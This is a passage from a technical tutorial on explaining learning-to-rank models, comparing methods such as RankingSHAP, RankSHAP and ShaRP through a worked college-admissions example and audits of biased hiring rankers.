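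If the replacement values come from the eight applicants, averaging fails in a different way. Gpa contributes 0.4 × (gpa − 4.25) to each score, and these deviations from the mean cancel out over the list. The same happens with sat and the essay, so all three averages are zero. Averaging over the first five applicants gives 0.06 for gpa, 0.14 for sat and 0.10 for the essay. These numbers measure how much each attribute raises the five above the average applicant, but they don't measure its effect on the order of the five.

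In *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020) also objected that there is no principled way to combine SHAP values from separate documents. In their tests, adding up the values for the top five documents was no better overall than using the top document alone.

### Small sets of features that preserve the order

Singh and colleagues looked instead for a small set of features that is enough to reproduce the ranking. They hide all the other features, let the ranker sort the items again, and compare the new order π′ with the original order π by Kendall's tau coefficient:

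$$\tau(\pi,\pi')=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A pair of items is concordant if both orders put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Kendall's τ coefficient is 1 minus twice the share of discordant pairs, so it is 1 for identical orders and −1 for a complete reversal. It carries the same information as the Kendall's tau distance.

Let F be the set of all features, F′ the chosen set, and R(F′) the order that the ranker produces when it sees only F′. Singh and colleagues define two measures:

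$$\text{validity}=\tau\bigl(R(F'),R(F)\bigr),\qquad \text{completeness}=-\tau\bigl(R(F\setminus F'),R(F)\bigr)$$

A set of features has high validity if the ranker can rebuild the order from it alone, and high completeness if the ranker cannot rebuild the order without it. When features are correlated, a set can have high validity but low completeness. If two features carry nearly the same information, either one may be enough for a valid explanation, but the ranker can still recover the order from the other.

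In the college table, the row rule would give the ranker credit for pairs that it leaves tied after masking, so the figures below count these ties as neither concordant nor discordant. They also exclude the Bob-Cal and Eli-Fay pairs, whose members have equal full scores, leaving 26 of the 28 pairs.

| Features shown | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
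| gpa | 11 | 7 | 8 | 0.15 |
| sat | 17 | 1 | 8 | 0.62 |
| essay | 19 | 2 | 5 | 0.65 |
| gpa, sat | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0.50 |
| gpa, essay | 20 | 3 | 3 | 0.65 |
| sat, essay | 23 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| all three | 26 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the essay is hidden for everyone, the first six applicants tie on their combined gpa and sat marks. All 13 tied pairs in the "gpa, sat" row come from this group, and the essay alone orders all 13 correctly.

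As a one-feature explanation, the essay has a validity of 0.65 and a completeness of −0.50. The best pair is sat and the essay, with a validity of 0.81. Its completeness is −0.15 because gpa alone reproduces little of the order.

With three features, it is easy to check every set, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from 100, so Singh and colleagues build up the set one feature at a time. They take a sample of item pairs from the original ranking. For each candidate feature, they compute how far the higher-ranked item in each pair outscores the other when the ranker is given only the candidate and the features already chosen. They multiply this margin by the number of ranks between the two items, add up the results, and keep the feature with the highest total. Margins are more useful than τ at this stage because they also show how safely a pair is in the right order.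 In a refined version, pairs with a comfortable margin drop out of the sample, so the next feature is chosen for how well it orders the remaining pairs. This makes the method less likely to pick several near-copies of the same feature.

Singh and colleagues tested the search on two public web-search datasets, MQ2008 with 46 features and MSLR with 136. For a LambdaMART ranker and sets of five features, the best version reached an average validity of 0.36 on MQ2008, against 0.14 for the better of the two sets chosen by SHAP. On MSLR the figures were 0.08 and 0.02. However, when they tried every set of three features on MQ2008, they found sets with an average validity of 0.76, more than twice what the step-by-step search achieved with five. Later work also uses validity and completeness. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, for example, uses both to test explanations of single scores.

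### From a set of features to a number for each

A selected set of attributes does not show how much they differ in importance. In the college example, a reader would learn only that sat and the essay belong in the explanation and gpa does not.

Rank-LIME, a 2023 method by Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, was an early attempt to give each feature a number for the whole list. Ordinary LIME fits its linear model by minimising the squared error in the scores. Rank-LIME instead uses a smooth approximation of NDCG, so the linear model learns to reproduce the order of the results.

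Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, took a simpler route that leaves SHAP untouched. They turn the whole ranking into one number and let SHAP explain that number. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The SHAP estimator picks a set S of features to keep and a row b from a collection of background data.
2. In every item on the list, the program keeps the features in S and overwrites all the others with the values from b. Every item gets the same replacement values.
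3. The ranker scores the altered items and sorts them into a new order π̃.
4. An objective function g turns this order into a number. The standard choice is g(π̃) = τ(π, π̃), the agreement with the original order.
5. The estimator treats this number as an ordinary model output and repeats the process with other choices of S and b.

The result is an ordinary Shapley value with a new outcome. For a list of items D, the expected outcome when the ranker sees only the features in S is

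$$\mathbb{E}_b\Bigl[g\bigl(R(m_{S,b}(D))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where m is the masking in step 2 and R is the ranker.

Step 2 fixes the problem with averaging by giving every item the same value for a hidden feature, so that feature cannot distinguish one item from another. The 2 points for a complete application get an attribution of exactly zero because hiding them never changes the order.

We can calculate the Shapley values for the applicants from the τ column in the table above. Revealing the essay first raises τ from 0 to 0.65. Revealing it after gpa raises τ from 0.15 to 0.65, and after sat from 0.62 to 0.81. Revealing it last raises τ from 0.50 to 1. With the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the average gain is 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.40 for sat and 0.10 for gpa. The three values add up to 1, the difference in τ between revealing all three attributes and revealing none.

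The essay gets half the credit for the order, although it has half the weight of either of the other marks and accounts for only 25% of the score variance. Osi's very low score dominates the variance shares, but the size of a margin doesn't affect Kendall's tau. Gpa's contribution is low because it tends to work against the actual order near the top. Revealing it after sat lowers τ from 0.62 to 0.50, because it removes the lead that Bob and Cal have over Dia, Fay and Kat.

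If a formula only adds up marks, the choice of b makes no difference. Hiding a mark adds the same constant to every score, which is equivalent to deleting the column. The result is the whole-column Shapley value that Standke and colleagues analysed. In a sum of trees, the replacement value can determine which branch an item takes, and therefore how much its other features affect its score, so the estimator has to average over many background rows.

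That is slow because every step re-ranks the entire list. Heuss and colleagues used 100 background rows for MQ2008 but only 20 for MSLR, which has three times as many features. Sampling can keep the absolute error of such values small, but Standke and colleagues show that it cannot always guarantee a small relative error. A feature with a value near zero may therefore be much more or less important, relative to other minor features, than its estimate suggests.

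### Changing the measure changes the question

An analyst who cares mainly about the interviews can replace τ in step 4 with a measure that counts only pairs containing at least one item from the top k, as Heuss and colleagues suggest. With k = 4, this leaves 20 of the 26 pairs and drops those among Fay, Kat, Leo and Osi.

| Pairs counted | gpa | sat | essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
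| Pairs with a top-four applicant | −0.08 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Pairs within the first six | −0.28 | 0.41 | 0.87 |

A negative value means that, on average, revealing the feature makes the order less like the actual one. Ranking by GPA alone would put Dia, Fay and Kat ahead of Bob and Cal. GPA has a small positive value for the whole list because it separates Leo and Osi from the others, but the narrower measures count that separation less or not at all.

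The last row also shows that a Shapley value can be harder to read than the table of subsets. Gpa and sat together leave the first six applicants tied, and the essay orders them perfectly. But sat gets 0.41 because sat alone agrees fairly well with the actual order, and gpa gets a negative value that partly cancels the 0.41.

Heuss (2025), in *Responsible Advice-Giving Systems*, gives formulas for further measures. One weights each item's change of rank so that moves at the top count more. Another uses an item's exposure, the attention its position is likely to attract, which is usually estimated as 1/log₂(1 + rank). (The printed formula omits the 1, so it divides by zero for the item in first place.) By this estimate, a move from second place to first raises exposure about sixteen times as much as a move from seventh to sixth. Analysts could also compare the positions of two groups of items,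 but Heuss leaves to future work whether this would reveal unfair treatment.

### A simulated talent search

Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on a ranker they had written themselves, so they knew how it worked. It scores job candidates by adding three numbers between 0 and 1, for skills, experience and grades. Universities grade on different scales, so the ranker uses the candidate's university to convert the grade. Candidates who do not meet the job requirements then keep a tenth of their score, and graduates of one disfavoured university keep 70%. Graduates of another, favoured university are exempt from the job requirements, which imitates a model that has learned nepotism from past hiring decisions.

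The researchers made up five lists of candidates and wrote down which features they expected to matter in each. They compared RankingSHAP with pointwise SHAP, which explains individual scores, and with a greedy search that selects at most two features.

| List | What the ranker should rely on | Pointwise SHAP | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: one grading scale, some candidates unqualified | Mostly the requirements, and the university a little | Correct | Selected neither |
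| Nepotism: adds an unqualified graduate of the favoured university | More on the university, less on the requirements | Correct | Correct |
| Qualified: everyone meets the requirements | Not on the requirements | Still rated the requirements as important | Correct |
| International: different grading scales | More on the university than in the average list | Missed the increase | Missed the increase |
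| Negative bias: adds a strong graduate of the disfavoured university | More on the university than in the average list | Missed the increase | Missed the increase |

RankingSHAP matched the expectations in all five lists. Pointwise SHAP went wrong on the qualified list because meeting the requirements raises every candidate's score there tenfold without affecting their order.

The greedy search failed partly because a selection lists features without showing how much the ranker relies on each. Heuss and colleagues imagine a second, unbiased ranker that uses the university only to convert grades. For both rankers, a selection of two features would probably consist of the university and the requirements, so an auditor could not tell the rankers apart. Attributions could show that the biased ranker relies more on the university than on the requirements.

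The university's value rises in the negative-bias list because the ranker unfairly penalises a graduate, and in the international list because the grades cannot be interpreted without it. An auditor would have to look at the candidates to tell which is the case. The value also does not show who gained or lost. By the published formula, the disfavoured graduate has the best record of the four candidates and ends up third, but the attribution for the list is a single positive number for "university".

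The simulation is also very small, with only three or four candidates in each list. With three candidates, τ can take only four values. The "correct" answers are the researchers' rough expectations of how the features should compare, not values calculated from the ranker. The simulation illustrates well why pointwise explanations mislead, but it is weak evidence about how RankingSHAP would perform on a list of a hundred items. Heuss repeated the simulation with milder penalties, and *RankingSHAP* (2025), the conference version of the paper, adds tests of faithfulness on standard datasets.

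### RankSHAP and the quality of the order

Chowdhury and colleagues also apply the Shapley formula to a whole list, but they start from a different number. Their value function V measures how good an order is, given a relevance grade for each item:

$$V=\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(\mathrm{rel}_j)\,h(j)$$

Here relⱼ is the relevance of the item in position j, g never decreases as relevance increases, and h never increases further down the list. NDCG, which RankSHAP uses, has this form. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the form by requiring that V not fall when an item becomes more relevant or when a more relevant item moves above a less relevant one. They state that only sums of this kind meet both requirements, but the square of such a sum also meets them. NDCG is still a reasonable choice.

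They then require four properties, or axioms, of any attribution for rankings:

- Rank-efficiency: the values of all the features add up to the difference in V between showing every feature and replacing every feature with its average.
- Rank-missingness: a feature that never changes V gets a value of zero.
- Rank-symmetry: two features that have the same effect on V in every combination get the same value.
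- Rank-monotonicity: if a feature adds at least as much to V in one ranker as in another, whatever the other features shown, its value in the first ranker is at least as high.

The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies all four for a given V.

RankingSHAP explains why a list has its order, whereas RankSHAP explains what makes that order good or bad. The difference is clearest when the ranker makes a mistake. Suppose the college later finds that Kat was the only applicant worth admitting, so she gets a relevance of 1 and everyone else gets 0. RankingSHAP still gives the essay the highest value, 0.50, because the essay contributed most to the actual order. RankSHAP, with NDCG as the value function and ties broken at random, gives the essay −0.19 because revealing it always pushes Kat down.

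Relevance grades are often unavailable, so Chowdhury and colleagues then infer them, for example from clicks or from the ranker's own scores. If the ranker's scores are used as the grades, its order is perfect by definition, and a drop in NDCG after masking measures a departure from that order. RankSHAP then works much like RankingSHAP with a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the list.

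Chowdhury and colleagues report that RankingSHAP violates all four axioms, but Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits the standard Shapley axioms from SHAP, because it applies SHAP to a ranker whose output is passed to an objective function. Heuss and colleagues are right, because the Shapley formula satisfies the axioms for any value function, including τ. In the college example, the values add up to the total change in τ. They need not add up to the change in NDCG, which RankingSHAP is not designed to explain.

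The case against RankingSHAP is based on a procedure that Heuss and colleagues' algorithm does not include. In that procedure, a second model imitates the ranker, and the program minimises the square of τ between their two orders. In one of the counterexamples, an irrelevant feature also changes the number of pairs that τ compares. But τ compares pairs of items, and revealing a feature adds no items to the list, so the number of pairs stays the same.

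Chowdhury and colleagues tested RankSHAP on text rankers, where the features are the words in the query and the documents. Hiding a word means deleting it everywhere. They sampled 250 queries each from MS MARCO, which has Bing queries and more than 8 million passages, and Robust04, which has about 528,000 news articles. The rankers were BM25, a classic word-matching formula, and models built on the language models BERT, T5 and Llama 2. For each query, every method produced attributions from 5,000 samples, and the seven most important words were kept. The researchers added up the attributions of the words in each document, sorted the documents by these totals, and used Kendall's tau to compare this order with the ranker's.

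| Ranker (MS MARCO) | Documents | EXS | Rank-LIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| BERT | 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Across all tests, RankSHAP scored 26% higher than the best competing method, and it came first in a small user study. A τ of 0.59 means that seven words were enough to put about 80% of the document pairs in the right order. With 100 documents, the share of correctly ordered pairs falls to about 70%, so a short list of words explains less of a long ranking.

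The test uses attributions as the weights of a simple linear ranker, which suits some attributions better than others. Neither RankSHAP nor RankingSHAP produces such weights. In a list of laptops where a low price helps, price would get a positive value because it helped determine the order. A reconstruction that multiplied prices by this value would then put the most expensive laptop first. The same problem arises with words whenever a word lowers a document's score. The results show that RankSHAP's values work better as weights, which is only indirect evidence that they describe the ranker better.

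Words may also be too small a unit for newer rankers, which compare the meaning of whole passages. *Listwise Explanation of Embedding-Based Rankings via Semantic Chunk Grouping* (Kim, Yoo and Kwak, 2026) groups related passages from all the documents and hides a whole group at once. The documents then share these groups much like the rows of a table share its columns.

### What a single candidate can learn

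A whole-list attribution is the same for everyone on the list. Bob and Kat would both read that the essay accounts for 0.50 of the order, although the essay put Bob first and keeps Kat out of the top four. That number doesn't explain why Kat came sixth. ShaRP, the framework from Pliatsika and colleagues, explains one item's score, rank or place in the top k. Heuss describes this focus on the individual item as the main difference between ShaRP and RankingSHAP.

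RankingSHAP can also address a single item if the objective function is that item's rank with a minus sign, so that higher values are better:

$$g(\tilde\pi)=-\,\mathrm{rank}(d\mid\tilde\pi)$$

Kat starts at rank 4.5, because all applicants tie when every attribute is hidden, and tied applicants share the average of their places. Her gpa moves her up 2.00 places, her sat score moves her down 0.75 and her essay moves her down 2.75. Together they move her down 1.5 places, from 4.5 to sixth. This explanation is specific to Kat, and the sign of each contribution shows whether that mark helped or hurt her.

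The masking still applies to the whole list, so hiding the essay shows what would happen if the college did not grade essays at all. Kat would then tie with the five applicants now above her. If only her own essay grade changed, from 2 to the average of 3.5, she would score 4.3, pass Eli and Fay, and take fourth place. This second calculation is closer to what an applicant wants to know, because she can improve her own essay but has no control over whether the college grades essays.

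## Which attributes put one item at its position?

Kat wants to know how her marks affected her position. ShaRP, from Pliatsika and colleagues, changes Kat's marks while keeping the other seven applicants' marks fixed, then divides the credit for her position among her marks.

### Three outcomes to explain

Dividing credit requires a decision about what the credit is for. ShaRP offers an item's score, its rank, or its presence in the top k. Let v be the item and S the set of features that keep their real values. ShaRP takes another row u from the table and overwrites the rest of v's features with the values from u. This gives a hybrid, written v_S u below. The hybrid then takes v's place in the table, and ShaRP averages the outcome over many rows u:

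$$q_{\text{score}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[f(v_S u)\bigr]$$

$$q_{\text{rank}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\mathrm{rank}(v_S u\mid D')\bigr]$$

$$q_{\text{top-}k}(S)=\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{rank}(v_S u\mid D')\le k\}\bigr]$$

Here f is the scoring function and D′ is the table with the hybrid in place of v. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the last formula gives the share of hybrids that reach the top k. Any of the three can be used in the Shapley formula, with ν(S) = q(S) − q(∅). For ranks, the sign is reversed because a smaller rank is better, so a positive contribution means places gained.

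The score is the right outcome to explain when a fixed threshold determines the decision, as when a bank lends to everyone who scores above 700 points. When only four applicants can be interviewed, the result also depends on the other applicants, who enter the calculation only through D′.

### Kat's sixth place

Kat's marks are 5 for gpa, 4 for sat and 2 for the essay. Her score is 4.0, just below the average of 4.1. In an explanation of her score, her gpa contributes +0.3 and her essay −0.3, which cancel out, and her sat contributes the remaining −0.1.

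One step of the calculation for rank replaces Kat's essay grade with each of the other seven applicants' grades in turn, keeping her gpa and sat fixed and giving her the better place in any tie. She would come first with Bob's or Cal's 5, third with Dia's 4, and fourth with any of the four remaining 3s. Her average rank would be (1 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 7 = 3, compared with her actual rank of 6. The same step gives an average rank of about 4.9 for sat and 6.7 for gpa. Kat would therefore move up three places on average with another applicant's essay grade, and down by less than one with another applicant's gpa.

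The difference arises because scores are close together just above Kat's and sparse below it. One more essay point would bring her level with Eli and Fay. A gpa of 4 would lower her score by twice as much as that essay point would raise it, but only Leo would overtake her.

Each of these steps hides one feature while the other two keep their real values. A full Shapley value averages such steps over all subsets of the features. ShaRP does this as follows, for any ranker that it can query:

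1. Choose a feature i and a set R of other features to replace. R may be empty.
2. Draw m rows from the other items, or use all of them for an exact answer.
3. For each row, build two hybrids. In one, the features in R take that row's values. In the other, feature i does so as well.
4. Put each hybrid into the table in place of the original item and find its rank. The second rank minus the first is the number of places that feature i was worth.
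5. Average this difference over the rows.
6. Repeat for every possible R. Average the results for sets of the same size, then average over the sizes.

To explain a score or a place in the top k, only step 4 has to change. With three marks there are eight combinations, few enough to work out by hand:

| Marks that stay Kat's own | Average rank | Share of hybrids in the top four |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.7 | 71% |
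| gpa | 2.9 | 86% |
| sat | 4.9 | 57% |
| essay | 6.4 | 0% |
| gpa, sat | 3.0 | 100% |
| gpa, essay | 4.9 | 43% |
| sat, essay | 6.7 | 0% |
| all three | 6.0 | 0% |

The Shapley formula turns these rows into one number per mark. The score line below uses the average of all eight applicants, and the other two lines use the seven rivals, as ShaRP does.

| Outcome | Starting value | gpa | sat | essay | Kat's actual value |
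|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.1 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 4.0 |
| Rank (places gained) | 3.71 | +1.10 | −0.83 | −2.55 | 6 |
| Place in the top four | 0.71 | +0.19 | −0.17 | −0.74 | 0 |

Kat's essay lowers her rank more than twice as much as her gpa raises it, and it lowers her chance of an interview nearly four times as much as her gpa raises it. If she had kept her gpa and sat but had any other applicant's essay, she would have placed in the top four or tied for fourth.

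The treatment of ties matters in so small a table. Under the row rule, which puts the earlier row first in a tie, an essay grade of 3 would leave Kat sixth, behind Eli and Fay. Her average rank with a borrowed essay would then be 4.9 instead of 3. The essay would still make the largest difference of the three marks, but by a much smaller margin. Tables with many tied scores are common enough that an explanation of a rank should include the rule for ties.

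### Earlier attempts, and some shortcuts

Researchers working on text search had faced the same choice of outcome years earlier. *EXS* (Singh and Anand, 2018) adapts LIME to explain one document's position. It deletes random words from the document to make 2,000 altered copies, scores them with the ranker, and fits a linear model that predicts relevance from the remaining words. LIME requires a probability, which EXS can derive from whether the copy outscores the document in place k, from how far its score falls below the top document's, or from its rank. *LIRME* (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) skips this conversion and, according to *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval* (Agarwal, 2024), fits a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) directly to the scores. Neither method needs text, and *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning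 to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) treats both as ways to score the features of a single item.

Explanations of this type can be unstable. In their paper on *ir_explain*, a software library that includes both methods, Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) lightly reworded a passage about daily life in Thailand without changing its meaning. Only three of the ten words in the EXS explanation stayed the same, and one of those, "important", went from counting in the passage's favour to counting against it. Because this is a single hand-picked example, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

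Other researchers have tried to explain ranks in tabular data without averaging over subsets. Pliatsika and colleagues describe a method by Yuan and Dasgupta (2023) that multiplies every feature's weighted value by the same factor, chosen to reflect the item's rank, so the features keep the proportions they have in the score. Kat's gpa would get 50% of the credit, her sat 40% and her essay 10%, which would not show her that the essay was the problem. DEXER, a tool for detecting groups that are under-represented near the top, fits a linear regression to the ranks and applies SHAP to that regression, so its explanations can be no better than a linear approximation of the ranking.

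Anahideh and Mohabbati-Kalejahi (2022) explain an item from its neighbours, by default the items within five to ten places above or below it. They assume that an item's rank doesn't move far. But in tests on artificial data, Pliatsika and colleagues found that items from anywhere in the top half could reach the top tenth when particular values changed.

### Texas A&M, explained twice

CSRankings orders 189 US computer science departments by their faculty's publications in four areas. The score is a kind of geometric mean that weights each area by its number of sub-areas (12 for systems, 7 for interdisciplinary research, 5 for artificial intelligence and 3 for theory). Texas A&M University ranks 34th, with a score of 3.94.

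Pliatsika and colleagues explained this result once as a score and once as a rank. For the score, interdisciplinary research contributes most, followed by AI and then systems, while theory pulls the score down. For the rank, systems comes first and all four areas help:

| Area | Places gained |
|---|---|
| Systems | 20.78 |
| AI | 19.52 |
| Interdisciplinary | 18.71 |
| Theory | 1.95 |
| Total | 60.96 |

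The starting point is 94.5, the average of the places from 1 to 188 that the other departments would hold among themselves. Subtracting the total contribution of 60.96 gives 33.54, close to the actual rank of 34. The published chart shows these contributions with minus signs because a lower number is a better rank. Pliatsika and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.46 to rounding, but rounding to two decimals cannot produce an error that large, so ties or sampling seem more likely.

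Much of the difference between the two explanations comes from what each treats as average. CSRankings scores range from 1.03 to 18.36, and a few very strong departments pull the mean up to 2.72, so more than 70% of departments score below it. An explanation of the score compares each department with this inflated mean, whereas an explanation of the rank counts each department as one place, however far ahead its score is.

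Pliatsika and colleagues explained both the scores and the ranks of fifty randomly chosen departments. In the score explanations, all four research areas contributed negatively from about rank 61 onwards, so even a department in the top third of the country would read that every area counted against it. In the rank explanations, this happened only from about rank 131. The contributions to the score also became so small and so similar that a department in 92nd place got much the same explanation as one in 183rd.

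The attributions for Texas A&M are not enough to support the advice Pliatsika and colleagues draw from them, which is to work on interdisciplinary research and AI to raise the score, and on systems to raise the rank. The attributions measure what the department's present record is worth compared with other departments' records, not what a further publication would bring. For example, Kat's gpa earned her 1.1 places, but she already has the top mark and can gain nothing more from it. The attributions for Texas A&M's three main areas are also within about two places of each other, which is too small a difference to give much reason for choosing one area over another.

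### How influence changes down the list

Attributions for single items can also be combined to describe a whole ranking. Pliatsika and colleagues computed one for every department and grouped the results into bands, each covering a tenth of the ranking. In the top fifth, systems contributes most to a department's rank, followed by AI. The paper is inconsistent about the lower bands. Its main text puts systems first in every band, but the chart's caption says AI overtakes systems below the top fifth. Theory contributes little to most ranks, but it helps departments get into the top tenth.

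Artificial data make the cause of such shifts easier to see. Pliatsika and colleagues generated tables of 2,000 items with two features, each with a weight of 0.5. In one table, the first feature followed a bell curve and the second was either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Although the weights were equal, the second feature decided whether an item landed in the top or bottom half, and the first decided only the order within each half. An explanation for an item just below the middle would show that its 0 lowered its position a great deal, even though its bell-curve value might be excellent.

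In another table, both features were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their typical contributions were equal within each band and fell steadily from the top of the list to the bottom. Individual contributions varied most in the middle, because an item needs two high values to reach the top but can reach the middle with two moderate values or with one high and one low. Two neighbours in the middle may therefore need very different explanations, and the average for their band would not describe either of them.

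### An audit of two learned rankers

The college and CSRankings publish their formulas, but Pliatsika and colleagues also tested ShaRP on learned rankers, using simulated data about a moving company that ranks job applicants. Each applicant has a sex, a race and a weight-lifting ability. In the company's past decisions, Black applicants had lower qualification scores than white applicants even though they could lift about as much. Women generally had lower lifting ability and lower scores, and Black women fared worst.

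The researchers trained two boosted-tree rankers on these decisions, one using XGBoost with a pairwise loss and the other using LightGBM with the LambdaRank objective. They then retrained both on data adjusted in an earlier study to remove the bias. Each test set had 2,000 applicants, and the researchers used ShaRP to explain the ranks of 100 of them, ten from each band.

| Ranker | Trained on the original data | Trained on the adjusted data |
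|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Ignores sex; race raises applicants by about 400 places through much of the list | Still ignores sex; race matters slightly less |
| LightGBM | Uses all three features; sex and race often matter most in the lower half | Lifting ability matters more, but sex and race still dominate |

Two standard packages trained on the same records had learned to discriminate in different ways. Neither accuracy figures nor the code would have revealed this. Pliatsika and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the adjustment worked only for the top tenth of the ranking, so a company that checked only the people it was about to hire could have concluded that the problem was solved.

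The finding that XGBoost ignores sex covers only direct use of that column, because ShaRP tests it by replacing an applicant's recorded sex and measuring the change in rank. Women in these data lift less on average, so a ranker that rewards lifting will tend to place them lower even if it doesn't use their sex. Whether that is fair depends on the job and can't be determined from attributions. The results for single bands are also uncertain because ShaRP explained only ten applicants in each. In the original XGBoost ranker, lifting ability helped applicants in the band from 70% to 80% and hurt those in the band just above. That difference may reflect how the model really behaves, or it may be due to which applicants were chosen.

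A further test used census records of adults in Alaska and Texas, with ten features each. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, estimated each person's chance of earning more than $50,000, and the researchers ranked people by that estimate. In Alaska, hours worked, marital status, age and race had the most influence on rank, and education mattered only in the top fifth. In Texas, education was one of the main influences and race had little effect. These results describe how the model ranks people in each state and don't show what causes anyone's income.

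### What the calculation costs

ShaRP is fast with five or six features. An exact explanation of one department's rank in CSRankings took 0.02 seconds. But the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. For the Alaskan records, with ten features and 3,546 people, the exact explanation of a single person's rank took about 1,957 seconds, or 33 minutes. That explanation requires more than three million hybrids of the person, and nearly all of the time goes into running the model on them, so explaining the score took just as long even though it needs no re-ranking.

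Sampling saves time because a Shapley value is an average, which a random sample can estimate. With 20 replacement rows per subset instead of all of them, the time fell to 45 seconds. ShaRP also stores the model's outputs and reuses them when the same hybrid comes up again. After it had stored outputs from explaining other people, a further explanation took about 9 seconds. In Texas, with 135,924 people, the same settings took 16 seconds for a rank and 8 for a score, because explaining a rank also requires finding each hybrid's place in the long list.

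An analyst can save more time by skipping the larger subsets, but this loses much more accuracy than using only 20 rows. If ShaRP replaces only a few features at a time, explaining one person's rank in Alaska takes about 2 seconds, but the contributions miss the actual rank by more than 500 places on average, about a sixth of the list. With 20 rows and subsets of every size, they miss it by about 20 places.

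## Why is one item ranked above another?

ShaRP's explanation of Kat's sixth place compares her with all seven other applicants at once, but applicants often have a narrower question. Eli may wonder why Dia is one place above him, and someone who isn't offered an interview will probably compare themselves with a particular person who was. A pairwise explanation shows why one chosen item ranks above another.

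### What people expect as an answer

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. People often leave the foil unsaid, although the right answer depends on it. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

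"Why is Dia third?" has the same ambiguity. The questioner may have expected Dia to be first, or Eli to be ahead of her. Naming the rival removes the ambiguity and makes the question easier to answer, because the answer can leave out anything the two items share. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that the answer must give a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Dia and Fay have the same gpa and sat, so only the essay can explain why Dia is ahead of Fay.

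The research behind this finding is mostly about everyday events and other people's behaviour, and none of the studies Miller describes tested explanations of rankings. The research gives a good reason to offer comparisons, but it does not show which way of computing them works best.

### Splitting the margin

For a weighted sum like the college's formula, the difference can be read off directly. Let a and b be two items with values aⱼ and bⱼ on feature j. The gap between their scores, or margin, is

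$$f(a)-f(b)=\sum_j w_j a_j-\sum_j w_j b_j=\sum_j w_j(a_j-b_j)$$

Each feature contributes one term to the difference in scores, its weight times the difference between the two items' values. Dia has 5, 4 and 4 for gpa, sat and essay, and Eli has 4, 5 and 3. Dia's higher gpa adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, her lower sat subtracts 0.4, and her higher essay value adds 0.2. The terms sum to 0.2, the difference between Dia's score of 4.4 and Eli's 4.2.

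| Pair | gpa | sat | essay | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dia over Eli | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eli over Fay | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dia over Fay | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kat over Leo | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Three of these margins are the same size, but their explanations differ. Dia and Eli have opposite strengths that cancel out, so their order depends on the essay. Kat ranks above Leo despite her essay. Eli and Fay tie, so only the row rule determines their order.

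This calculation needs no masking or average applicant. Subtracting two separate score explanations gives the same result because the average cancels out. Dia's Shapley values are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, and Eli's are −0.1, +0.3 and −0.1, so the differences are again +0.4, −0.4 and +0.2. The exact split also works for any ranker that adds up one curve per feature, such as the additive models of Zhuang and colleagues. Each term is then the difference between the two items' heights on that feature's curve.

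### How much of the contest each feature accounts for

A margin of 0.2 can hide larger differences that pull in opposite directions. Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, proposes measuring each feature's part in the contest without regard to which side it favours:

$$\rho_j=\frac{|w_j(a_j-b_j)|}{\sum_k |w_k(a_k-b_k)|}$$

Cheng calls ρⱼ the influence share. For Dia and Eli, the absolute values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so gpa and sat each have a 40% share and the essay has 20%. A pair with identical marks, such as Bob and Cal, has no shares because the formula would divide by zero.

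Cheng proves that this is the only way to divide up the absolute values that stays consistent when a feature is split into parts. Consistency here means that the parts divide the feature's old share in proportion to their sizes and every other share stays the same. The proof starts with the total as a single block, whose share must be 100%, and then cuts the block into the individual features. The rule fixes how the share divides at each cut, so each feature's share is its size divided by the total.

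The theorem's guarantee is limited because it takes the absolute values as given. Suppose the sat mark is the sum of a maths part, where Eli leads Dia by 0.6 points of score, and a verbal part, where Dia leads Eli by 0.2. The net effect is still −0.4. But if the two parts are listed separately, their absolute values add up to 0.8, and the combined share of sat rises from 40% to 57%, even though the ranker and the ranking have not changed. Shares therefore depend on how finely the analyst divides the features, as Cheng acknowledges for models in general.

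Averaging the shares over many pairs gives a global measure. Over the 27 pairs of applicants who differ in at least one mark, the averages are 36% for the essay, 33% for gpa and 31% for sat. The essay had the smallest share of the score variance, but it comes first here because Osi's very low score no longer dominates. An analyst can give more weight to pairs near the top. Cheng also suggests comparing the averages before and after a change to the ranker. If one feature's share rises, the others must fall by the same total, since the shares always add up to 100%.

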